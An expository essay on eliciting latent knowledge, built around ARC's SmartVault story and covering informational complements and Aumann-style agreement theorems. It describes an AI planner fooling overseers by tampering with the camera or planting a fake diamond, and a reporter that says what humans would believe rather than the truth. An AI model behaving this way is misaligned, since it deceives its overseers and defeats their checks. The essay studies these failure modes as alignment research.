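# Eliciting latent knowledge when the overseer and the model hold complementary information

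## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot check. Developers usually train a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct, which works as long as people can judge them. On harder questions, the same training might produce a model that gives true answers or one that gives answers people would believe, and nobody can tell which by grading the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend, named the problem in December 2021, and most of the vocabulary dates from then.

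In practice, the overseer (the person, team or trusted system that asks the questions and gives the feedback) may well know things that the model does not. Discussions of ELK mostly assume that the model has the relevant knowledge and the overseer lacks it. When each holds part of that knowledge, an honest model might be unable to answer the question that matters, even though the two could answer it together. The ordinary version of the problem already provides most of the concepts needed to think about this case.

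### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem through a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (the devices through which a computer acts on its surroundings). The owner, who is the overseer, can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the owner has an AI system operate them.

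The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. A person can follow a few of the candidate sequences step by step. Most are far too complicated, but a person can still watch the predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. The owner trains another model to imitate those judgments, and a planner searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

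Some robots now plan in roughly this way, which Christiano and colleagues offered as a caricature. The humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) has a model, trained on past interactions, that predicts the camera frames that would follow each candidate block of commands. A scorer rates the predicted frames for progress on the task (how high the object has risen during a grasp, for instance), and the robot carries out the best candidate that passes its checks. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), other systems score candidate actions on internal representations instead of predicted frames, which reduces the computation needed for prediction but makes the forecasts harder to inspect.

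The SmartVault's planner selects for footage that looks good to a human judge. A plan can produce such footage by keeping the diamond on its pedestal, but also by putting a convincing fake there or by tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. If the search finds a plan that uses a fake or a tampered camera, the judge sees a diamond on a pedestal and approves the plan.

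More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set. The owner would also be buying equipment to protect the diamond from its own security system. Sending someone to look in person has the same problem, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

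Their preferred solution is to ask the predictor. It correctly predicted the footage for a period when the camera had stopped showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. It "knows" about the tampering in that sense. They admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and use informal criteria instead. An important one is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model achieves a lower training error because of it.

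The owner can ask simple questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the model honestly answers "no", the owner has enough reason to reject the plan without having to learn how the trick works.

### Direct translator and human simulator

To get answers in words, the owner adds a reporter, an extra output branch that reads the predictor's internal state and responds to questions. An obvious way to train it is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. The owner asks people what happened in each episode and trains the reporter to match their answers, hoping that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow what happens.

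To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables that point to it.

The predictor's net has one node each for the first stretch of video, the actions, and the second stretch of video, plus many others that could represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a diamond. The predictor sets the first stretch and the actions to their known values, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs its forecast of the second stretch. The training data is labeled by a human with a different net, who sees both stretches of video and the actions, infers what probably happened, and uses the relevant nodes to answer the question.

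A reporter can link the two nets in more than one way. The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences about the world into the human's terms. Suppose the human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match.

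The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and gives the answer the human would have reached.

When a robber takes the diamond in plain view, the predictor represents it as gone and a human viewer would see that it is gone, so the direct translator and the human simulator both answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal. If the robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no such swaps, because the labellers could not have labelled them correctly.

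So the two reporters have the same training error if the labels are flawless, and it is unclear which one gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its error, would find. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved an impossibility theorem for a version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

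Christiano and colleagues analyze a predictor that is a Bayes net, though they expect real models to mix heuristics, several kinds of internal model and algorithms nobody has thought of. They want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one coherent case of failure is enough to reject a proposal. They test their own proposals this way, as a game between a builder and a breaker. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty any easier to train. Their argument establishes that this training could produce a human simulator, but leaves open how likely that is.

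The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the remedies it explored in 2021, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. But *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses the pair of reporters to explain the problem.

### Latent variables, honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2021 account of ELK never specified whom "latent" knowledge is hidden from, and they supply a definition. They draw the environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it makes that decision. Variables with such an arrow are observable for that agent at that decision, and all others are latent for it.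 A variable can therefore be latent for one agent and observable for another, or latent for an agent at one decision and observable at a later one. ELK aims to learn about variables that are latent for the overseer, whether or not they are also latent for the model.

The running example is a weather reporter. An AI system and its overseers read the same reports, which contain measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the system answers questions about the weather. Feedback is simple for a question about temperature, since the system gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the measurement and 0 if it does not.

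Now someone asks whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded sunshine, so it is latent for both the system and the overseers. But sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to guess fairly well from them. The overseers cannot score that guess against the true value, because the reward can depend only on variables they observe.

What should the system answer? Friedl and colleagues separate two standards. Write $Y$ for the variable in question and $o$ for everything the system observes when it answers. An answer $y$ is truthful if $Y = y$ in the actual environment. It is honest if

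$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) = \max_{v} P_A(Y = v \mid o),$$

where $v$ runs over all the values that $Y$ could take, and $P_A$ is probability according to the system's own model of the environment, which may differ from the real one. In words, the honest answer is the value that the system itself finds most probable, given what it has observed.

Suppose the report shows a warm, dry day and the system gives sunshine a probability of 0.7. Then "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the sky was actually overcast and the answer is false.

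The definition covers only a single best guess, so a system that is 51 per cent sure of sunshine gives the same honest answer as one that is 99 per cent sure. Friedl and colleagues chose this partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions to people. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the answer harder to combine with other evidence, because the answer doesn't show how sure the system was.

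An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or because they misjudge the information they have. The same paper illustrates this with a football referee who has to call offside from linesmen's reports. In the first case, the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, and the referee follows them on a day when they are wrong. The referee reasoned well but lacked information. In the second case, the linesmen never err, but the referee is convinced that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. Better reasoning would have corrected only this second call, because the referee had all the information needed but a bad model of where it came from.

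### Where the gap in knowledge comes from

A model can know more than its overseer because it observes more. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow into Galle's decision node, which represents the extra information he had. An AI system is in Galle's position when it reads logs or sensor feeds that its overseer never opens, and the overseer could in principle catch up by looking at them.

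Seeing the model's observations does not help the overseer when the model draws better inferences from them. For example, a drone might stream data from its camera and its LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and the true shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both. But the operator cannot interpret the raw LiDAR points, while the drone's software may estimate shapes and distances from them quite accurately.

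The SmartVault is mostly a problem of this kind, because its labellers see the whole action sequence but cannot work out what it does. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, under conditions that look innocuous to anyone who does not know the physics.

That case is already partly a difference of concepts, which the ELK literature calls ontology mismatch. A predictor might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast events from principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries most about messier mismatches, in which the model's internal categories don't line up with human ones at all, rather than being finer or coarser versions of them. In the extreme, nothing in the model corresponds neatly to "diamond". *ARC's first technical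 report*, the announcement that accompanied the 2021 publication, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system and its overseers share one set of variables. They concede that without this assumption, it is unclear what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable missing from one's world model. The assumption is only a minor limitation for a study of complementary information, since two parties can use the same concepts and still each hold facts that the other lacks.

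### The assumption that the model has everything the overseer has

In the main examples, the model has information the overseer lacks, but not the reverse. The SmartVault's labellers work from the video and the actions, which the predictor also processes. The human simulator depends on this overlap, because it can reproduce a labeller's conclusion only if whatever the labeller looked at is available inside the predictor. Similarly, the weather overseers read the same reports as their system, and the drone's operator gets the same feeds as the drone.

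Christiano and colleagues mention the opposite possibility in a parenthesis, while considering a scheme in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the labels. They say this operator may sometimes think of something that fools even the AI, and the direct translator would then be penalized for reporting exactly what the predictor represents. They hope only that the direct translator avoids unnecessary penalties of this kind.

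The diagrams of Friedl and colleagues allow more cases, because each party has its own set of observables and neither set has to contain the other. In a variant of the weather example, the wind gauge jams and the overseers check the system's answers against a different station. But they use that station's readings only to grade the answers. Nobody gives the readings to the system or combines them with its reports to work out what the weather was.

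The usual picture therefore depends on the model having all the relevant information that the overseer has, though authors seldom state this assumption. If it holds, an honest answer from a capable model is as good as any the two could reach together, and the only task is to get the model to answer honestly. The assumption fails if the overseer knows even one relevant fact that the model doesn't.

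## What it means for two parties' information to be complementary

An overseer can know something relevant that the model doesn't and still have little to add. If a guard tells the owner that the vault looked undisturbed, and the model's sensors already indicate the same thing, the guard's report should barely change the model's answer. At the other extreme, what the model knows may be useless for the question until somebody supplies a missing fact. "Complementary" could describe either situation, but economists and computer scientists have proposed several more exact definitions.

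### The two-case example

A small change to the SmartVault produces the extreme case. The owner has two display cases, one on the left and one on the right, with the real diamond in one and a replica in the other. The owner arranged them and knows which is which, but is away travelling when a thief empties one of them at night. The security model tracked the thief and knows which case is empty, but it can't tell a diamond from a replica. The owner asks whether the real diamond is gone.

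This illustrative story does not come from the ELK literature. Let $O$ be the case that holds the real diamond, which only the owner knows, and let $M$ be the case that the thief robbed, which only the model knows. Let $Y$ be true if the real diamond is gone, which happens exactly when $M = O$. Suppose $O$ and $M$ are independent and each is equally likely to be left or right.

If the thief robbed the left case, the real diamond is gone only if the owner had put it there, and the model gives that a probability of 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 if the thief robbed the right case, so knowing which case was robbed doesn't help the model tell whether the diamond is gone. The owner is no better off, knowing where the diamond was but not which case the thief robbed. Either of them would be certain of the answer if they learned the other's fact.

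Mutual information puts numbers on this. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(Y = y)\,\log_2 P(Y = y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has about 0.72 bits, and an event that is certain has none. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, after someone learns $X$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the reduction in uncertainty:

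$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Before anyone learns anything, $Y$ has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning $M$ leaves the probability of $Y$ at 0.5, so $I(M;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Likewise, $I(O;Y) = 0$. Learning both facts removes all the uncertainty, so $I(M,O;Y) = 1$ bit.

This structure is standard. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use an abstract version as their first example of complements, in which the outcome depends on whether two random bits match. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use it to show how two people can agree on a probability of 0.5 even though their pooled information would determine the outcome.

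Most real cases will be less clean. Suppose the model knows, perhaps from the owner's habits, that the real diamond is in the left case with probability 0.8, while the thief is still equally likely to rob either case. The model's honest credence that the diamond is gone is then 0.8 if the thief robs the left case and 0.2 if the thief robs the right. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so $M$ alone now carries about 0.28 bits about $Y$, and the model's best guess is right four times in five.

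The owner's fact, $O$, still carries no information on its own, because the thief may have gone either way. The two facts together still carry 1 bit, so $O$ adds 0.72 bits for someone who already knows $M$.

### Four ways to divide the relevant facts

The table below shows four arrangements, all variations on the same story. The diamond is equally likely to be gone or safe beforehand. A "report" is evidence about whether the real diamond is gone. Each report is right 80 per cent of the time, and different reports err independently. The last three columns give the mutual information with $Y$ in bits.

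| Arrangement | Model has | Overseer has | Model alone | Overseer alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side's information contains the other's | $M$ and $O$ | $O$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The two overlap | Reports A and B | Reports B and C | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Each has something the other lacks | Report A | Report B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| The two are worth more together than apart | $M$ | $O$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

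The ELK literature usually assumes that the model knows everything the overseer knows, in which case the overseer adds nothing. In the other three rows, the two sides' information is complementary in the broad sense, because each holds something relevant that the other lacks. Only the last row shows informational complements, which is the strict sense of the term.

The two senses need separate names because, in the row with one report each, each party has something to teach the other even though their signals are informational substitutes. Report B is worth 0.28 bits to someone with no evidence but only 0.18 bits to someone who already has report A, because the reports usually agree. An honest model does fairly well alone in that row, and the overseer's report improves the answer somewhat. With $M$ and $O$, the model can do no better than guess until it learns the overseer's fact.

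Partial information decomposition makes the same distinction more finely, by splitting what two sources jointly reveal about a target into four parts. According to *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017), which credits the scheme to Williams and Beer, these are the redundant information that both sources contain, the unique information in each, and the synergy that is available only to someone who observes both. Write them as $R$, $U_M$, $U_O$ and $S$. Then

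$$I(M;Y) = R + U_M, \qquad I(O;Y) = R + U_O,$$

$$I(M,O;Y) = R + U_M + U_O + S.$$

Subtracting the first two from the third leaves $S - R$. So two signals together provide more bits of information than the sum of what each provides alone exactly when their synergy exceeds their redundancy. In the two-case example, the synergy is 1 bit and the other terms are zero.

A pair of signals can therefore contain synergy and still look like substitutes, if it contains more redundancy. The amounts of synergy and redundancy depend on the measure. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) describes general agreement on the four terms for two sources but numerous proposals for what a measure of redundancy should satisfy. The difference $S - R$ doesn't depend on the measure, because the three mutual informations determine it.

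### Complements in every decision

Bits measure how much uncertainty a signal (the economists' word for a piece of information) removes, regardless of how it will be used. Economists usually evaluate a signal by how it affects the payoff from a decision. Let $V(X)$ be the expected payoff of someone who learns $X$ and then takes the best available action, and let $V(\varnothing)$ be the expected payoff of someone who acts without any signal.

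Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2007), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals complements if, in every decision problem,

$$V(M,O) - V(O) \;\geq\; V(M) - V(\varnothing).$$

The left side is the value of $M$ to someone who already has $O$, and the right side is its value to someone with no other signal. The signals are substitutes if the inequality is reversed in every decision problem. "Every decision problem" means all possible actions, payoffs and prior probabilities.

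Suppose the owner scores 1 for correctly guessing whether the diamond is gone and 0 otherwise. In the two-case example, a guess based on $M$ alone, $O$ alone or neither is right half the time, and a guess based on both is always right. The left side is therefore 0.5 and the right side is 0.

The same is true for all other decisions. Börgers and colleagues prove that two signals are complements whenever one of them has the same probability distribution whatever the truth is. That signal is worthless alone, and extra information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it optimally, so the inequality must hold. The owner's fact meets this condition in both versions of the example. Even when the diamond is on the left with probability 0.8, that probability doesn't depend on whether the thief took the diamond or the replica.

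The theorem also covers knowledge about how reliable other knowledge is. Börgers and colleagues give an example in which one signal indicates the true state and the other indicates only how precise the first is. An overseer might hold the second kind of signal after learning that a technician recalibrated one of the model's sensors last week. The model could use this information to judge how far to trust the sensor's readings, though the recalibration alone is not evidence about the diamond.

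In a simple setting, there are two possible states and two symmetric signals that each take two values. Seen alone, a given value points to the same state whichever signal it comes from, if it points to either state. The signals are complements if and only if, for at least one value, seeing both signals take that value points to the other state or to neither. One signal can change the meaning of another, as the key to a code does for a coded enemy message. Similarly, if a diamond was in one of two cases, news that a thief robbed the left case is bad if the diamond was on the left and good if it was on the right.

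Substitutes are much rarer under this definition. In the same simple setting, two signals are substitutes only if they are perfectly correlated, like two advisers who always say the same thing. The two independent reports in the table are neither complements nor substitutes. Börgers and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs of signals are neither, and expect more to qualify as one or the other if the definition covers a smaller class of decisions.

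### Why the classification depends on the decision

Chen and Waggoner keep the inequality but apply it to one decision and one set of prior probabilities at a time. They illustrate the need for this with temperature and dew point. The two readings are complements for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because rain is likely when they are close together. They are substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress, who learns less from either reading after seeing the other.

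The two reports about the diamond can also be either complements or substitutes. Suppose the owner again earns 1 for a correct guess. With one report, the owner can guess correctly 80 per cent of the time. A second report either agrees with the first or leaves the probabilities at fifty-fifty. The owner wouldn't gain by changing the guess in either case, so the reports are substitutes for this decision.

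Now suppose the owner can shut down the whole museum. Closing gains 1 if the diamond is gone and loses 9 if it is safe, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 0.9. A single report of theft raises that probability to 0.8, which isn't enough, so either report alone is worth nothing. Two reports of theft raise it to 0.94, so the owner closes the museum. Seeing both reports is worth 0.14 on average, so they are complements for this decision.

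Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a medical case of the same kind. A clinician has bedside observations and an AI system has patterns from historical records, and the two are independent given whether the patient has the disease. If the disease is very rare and treatment requires a high probability of disease, neither source may justify treatment alone, but the two together sometimes do. They also prove that the ratio of the AI signal's value to the human to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. A model's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help a particular overseer.

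Whether two sources of information are complementary also depends on what the decision-maker believes beforehand. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, keep two sources and the payoffs fixed and vary only the starting belief. At one belief, a source that could not change the decision by itself raises the value of the other from 0.068 to 0.085. At another, each source is worth 2.5 alone, but either loses almost all its value once the decision-maker has consulted the other, because both help with the same choice between two actions. They prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if some result from the first would change which action is best.

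Shah and colleagues note that their formula for the interaction describes the real effect only when the sources are independent given the true state. $M$ and $O$ are not independent in this sense, because someone who knows that the diamond is gone can work out where it was by learning which case the thief robbed. In the two-case example, the formula gives an interaction of zero and misses the whole effect.

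### Definitions based on independence

Kong and Schoenebeck use simpler definitions, which they take from earlier work on prediction markets and which mention no decision at all. Signals are substitutes if they are independent given the outcome, and complements if they are independent outright. An identity shows why these conditions are natural when one measures value in bits:

$$I(M,O;Y) - I(M;Y) - I(O;Y) = I(M;O \mid Y) - I(M;O).$$

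The left side is the information the two signals give about $Y$ together, minus the sum of what each gives alone. The term $I(M;O \mid Y)$ is the information each signal gives about the other to someone who already knows the outcome. The difference cannot be negative if the signals are independent, because $I(M;O)$ is then zero, and it cannot be positive if they are independent given the outcome, because $I(M;O \mid Y)$ is then zero. In the two-case example with fair coins, $M$ and $O$ are independent, but someone who knows $Y$ can work out either one from the other, so the difference is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

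Measuring information in bits corresponds to valuing it for a particular decision, giving a probability forecast under the log scoring rule. This rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Chen and Waggoner confirm that the independence conditions work for this rule and show that they can fail for others. For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.9 and two reports are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently given whether the event happens. One contrary report lowers the probability only to 0.69, while two lower it to 0.36. These reports are complements under the quadratic scoring rule, which penalises squared errors, but substitutes under Kong and Schoenebeck's definition.

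Conversely, independent signals can be substitutes. Suppose someone is offered a bet that costs 0.75 and pays 1 if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. Seeing one coin before deciding is worth 1/8, and seeing both is worth 3/16. The second coin adds only 1/16, less than the 1/8 it would be worth alone, so the coins are substitutes for this bet even though they are independent.

Chen and Waggoner add the complication that each party usually holds a bundle of facts. Suppose each party has a copy of the answer to one question and one half of the answer to another, as in the two-case example. Compared as wholes, the bundles count as substitutes if the duplicated answer is worth slightly more, and as complements if the divided answer is.

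Chen and Waggoner therefore define three levels of each term. The weak version compares whole signals, the moderate version also requires the inequality to hold for any fixed summary of a signal, and the strong version extends this to noisy summaries. The levels matter when a party can choose how much to reveal, as traders do when they delay disclosing information to a market.

For an overseer and a model, the decision-specific definition is the most useful of these, provided that the decision is specified. The question "Is the diamond gone?" does not specify one. An overseer who will reject any plan with a 10 per cent chance of theft needs different evidence from one who will act only when theft is nearly certain, and the same two facts may be complements for one overseer and substitutes for the other. The two-case example does not depend on the decision in this way because it meets the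 stricter standard of Börgers and colleagues.

### A scan and a patient's history

A realistic example comes from radiology, where a model may have only a scan, while the clinician who questions it also knows the patient's history. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a vision model estimates the chance of heart dysfunction from a chest X-ray and the clinician has the radiologist's report and the medical history.

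A patient's history can change what a finding means. *Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025), which presents a model that writes reports from images alone, notes that a subtle opacity (a pale patch on the image) has different implications if it is new than if earlier scans already showed it. According to *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018), recent anaesthesia would incline a radiologist to diagnose atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, while a history of fever would favour pneumonia.

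The opacity resembles the version of the two-case example in which the model has a hint about the diamond's location. The model sees an opacity, which gives it some reason to suspect new disease. The clinician knows only that the patient had one five years ago, and can infer little from that about what has happened since. Someone with both facts can tell whether anything has changed, so the history may be more useful to a person who has the scan than to one who doesn't.

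But the two sources can overlap heavily. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context (2025)* reports that discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays often contain enough information to predict the disease labels of later chest X-rays without the images. To the extent that a summary and a scan both reflect the same long-standing condition, they are more like the two advisers who use the same sources.

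Guo and colleagues define the complementary value of the clinician's information as how much it improves the best achievable decision over one based on the model's recommendation alone. This value measures complementary information in the broad sense, since it is positive whenever the clinician's notes add something useful, even if they would have been worth more to someone without the recommendation. Testing whether the signals are informational complements also requires measuring what the notes are worth alone.

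In prostate cancer, a well-studied disease, it is still unclear which parts of a patient's history add to what a scan shows. Earlier studies disagree on whether clinical information improves AI models that read MRI scans, so *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this. The study will compare models that use the images, the clinical variables, or both, and will add and remove variables one at a time.

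Radiologists at Huang and colleagues' hospital score their suspicion of cancer on a five-point scale that lets them take into account blood tests and earlier biopsies as well as the image. A model that receives both this score and the blood test may therefore get some of the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues plan to record where each variable came from and test whether its source affects its contribution.

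*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays, 15 with no additional information, 15 with AI assistance, 15 with the clinical history, and 15 with both. These four conditions correspond to the four values in the inequality of Börgers and colleagues, for someone who always has the X-ray. If AI assistance improves the radiologists' decisions more when they also have the history, the two behave as complements for them. The two might not behave this way even when the underlying information is complementary, because the definitions assume that people make the best possible use of what they learn, and radiologists may not.

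## Why honest answers may not be enough

Suppose someone solves ELK completely, and the travelling owner in the two-case example has a perfectly honest security model. The owner asks whether the real diamond is gone, and the model answers that the probability is 50 per cent. The owner had already reached that figure alone, so learns nothing from the answer.

The general argument has three steps:

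1. An honest model reports what it believes, given what it has observed.
2. If its information and the overseer's are informational complements, the model's belief about the question may be the same whatever it has observed.
3. An honest answer may therefore tell the overseer nothing, even when the pooled answer is certain.

The first step is only a definition. The second is a mathematical fact from research in economics and computer science on people who exchange beliefs. Applying that fact to ELK is an inference from this research, not a published theorem.

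If the model gives a single best guess instead of a probability, and "gone" and "safe" are each 50 per cent likely, either answer counts as honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition. A model that answered "safe" after every robbery would meet the definition and be wrong half the time.

The argument shows only that an honest answer *may* be uninformative. In the version of the example where the model has a hint that the real diamond is probably on the left, its answer depends on which case the thief robbed. Suppose the owner put the diamond on the right and the model reports an 80 per cent chance that it was stolen. An owner who knows about the hint can infer that the model saw a robbery on the left and that the diamond is therefore safe, but one who takes the figure at face value will think the diamond is probably gone.

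### What the agreement theorems guarantee

Agreement between two honest parties with different evidence may not be enough reason to trust the figure they agree on, though a theorem by Robert Aumann can seem to suggest that it is. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the two figures must be equal. Aaronson (2005) points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this holds even if neither person has any idea what sort of evidence the other has.

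The proof works by averaging. If it is common knowledge that the model's probability is $p$, there is a set of possible situations that both parties know includes the real one, and the model's probability would be $p$ in every situation in that set. The probability of the event over the whole set is then also $p$. The same reasoning for the owner gives $q$ over the same set, so $p = q$. In the two-case example, the set contains all four combinations of where the diamond was and which case the thief robbed. The diamond is gone in two of them, so the probability over the whole set is 0.5, although anyone who knew which combination was real would say 0 or 1.

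Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how the two probabilities become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two people who take turns announcing their current probabilities. Each announcement lets the listener rule out every situation in which the speaker would have announced something else. If there are finitely many situations, the two must eventually agree. An outside observer may see no progress until they do. For any number $n$, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for $n - 1$ steps and then agree at step $n$.

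They may also settle on a different figure from the one they would reach by sharing their information directly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described these cases as rare, since with probability 1 their process leads to the pooled answer in one step. Unless the prior probabilities are balanced in just the right way, different observations lead to different probabilities, so an exact probability reveals the observation behind it. In the version with the hint, if the diamond were on the left with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5, the model would answer 0.501 or 0.499, and the owner could in principle tell which case the thief had robbed.

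An overseer can infer what a model observed from its honest probability only if the model states that probability with unlimited precision. An answer of "about 50 per cent" would conceal the difference between 0.501 and 0.499. The overseer must also know the model's prior and everything it could have observed, and people know neither of these things about a large neural network.

Aaronson asked how long such conversations take. For two people to agree on a probability to within $\varepsilon$, except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, they need to exchange on the order of

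$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, this is about 1,000, up to a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how much the two people know. By contrast, working out even an approximate value of a randomly chosen function of their combined knowledge generally requires a conversation whose length grows in proportion to that knowledge. Agreement can be much cheaper than finding the answer.

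The same bound holds if each message is only two bits long. In one such protocol, each party says "high", "low" or "medium" depending on how its estimate compares with that of an outsider who has heard the conversation so far but has no private information. Unless the thresholds were extremely fine, the model would say "medium" whether its estimate was 0.501 or 0.499. The owner would also say "medium", and the conversation would end without either learning anything.

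Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof of fast agreement that also shows what can go wrong. They count the bits of information the conversation has revealed about the answer, which can't exceed one for a yes-or-no question. As long as someone holds private information that would reveal more than $\varepsilon$ bits by itself, the next round of exact announcements reveals more than $\varepsilon/2$ bits. This can happen at most $2/\varepsilon$ times. The conversation then stops, because nobody has anything left that would reveal much by itself. In the two-case example, each party's fact reveals nothing by itself, so the conversation stops before revealing anything.

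The result is a false consensus, in which both parties announce the same belief although their pooled information would change it. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) measures how false a consensus is by its "regret", the amount of information that the parties have failed to combine. The regret in the two-case example is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The paper studies pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and models perception as a conversation among parts of the brain. When the parts hold complementary information, the order in which they contribute can change the conclusion they reach. If the same is true of an overseer questioning a model, the order of the questions could affect what the two conclude.

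A false consensus can lead to a very poor outcome. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two parties who want the same thing and exchange messages before someone acts. They construct cases in which the parties agree at once on which action seems best but get a payoff of at most $2^{-c/2}$, on a scale with a maximum of 1, where $c$ is the number of bits that the best possible conversation would use. If that conversation would use ten bits, the parties get at most about 0.03.

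Talking for longer helps, but sometimes very slowly. Bedaywi and colleagues define "lasting agreement" as the point after which the agreed action would never change, and prove that it guarantees a payoff of at least $2^{-c/2}$. In some problems that a few bits would solve, the number of rounds needed to reach this point is proportional to the number of things each party might have observed. With a million possible observations, that could mean about a million rounds, although either party could state its observation outright in 20 bits.

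All these theorems describe ideal reasoners. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice puts it at 90 per cent. If they reasoned as the theorem assumes, Alice should expect Bob to revise his figure to 90 per cent, on average, after hearing hers. Few people change their minds like this in real conversations. But the two-case example doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly, so more rational overseers would face the same problem.

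### When agreement is enough

Agreement is a much better guide to accuracy when the two parties' information is substitutable, meaning it has diminishing returns, than when it is complementary. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that when two parties with substitutable information have estimates close to each other, both estimates are also close to the answer they would reach by pooling what they know.

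Let $a$ be the model's probability, $b$ the overseer's, and $p$ the pooled answer. The theorem states that

$$\text{if } \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big] \leq \varepsilon, \text{ then } \mathbb{E}\big[(a-p)^2\big] \leq 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

and the same is true of $b$. The averages are over everything the two might have observed. The way in which they reached agreement doesn't matter.

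The theorem needs a condition called rectangle substitutes. At any point in a conversation, what the parties have said narrows the model's possible observations to some set $S$ and the overseer's to some set $T$. (In a grid with one party's observations as rows and the other's as columns, the two sets mark out a rectangle.) Write $p_{MO}$ for the pooled answer, $p_{SO}$ for the overseer's belief, $p_{MT}$ for the model's belief, and $p_{ST}$ for the belief of an outsider who has only heard the conversation. The condition is that for every $S$ and $T$,

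$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{MO} - p_{SO})^2 \mid S,T\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{MT} - p_{ST})^2 \mid S,T\big].$$

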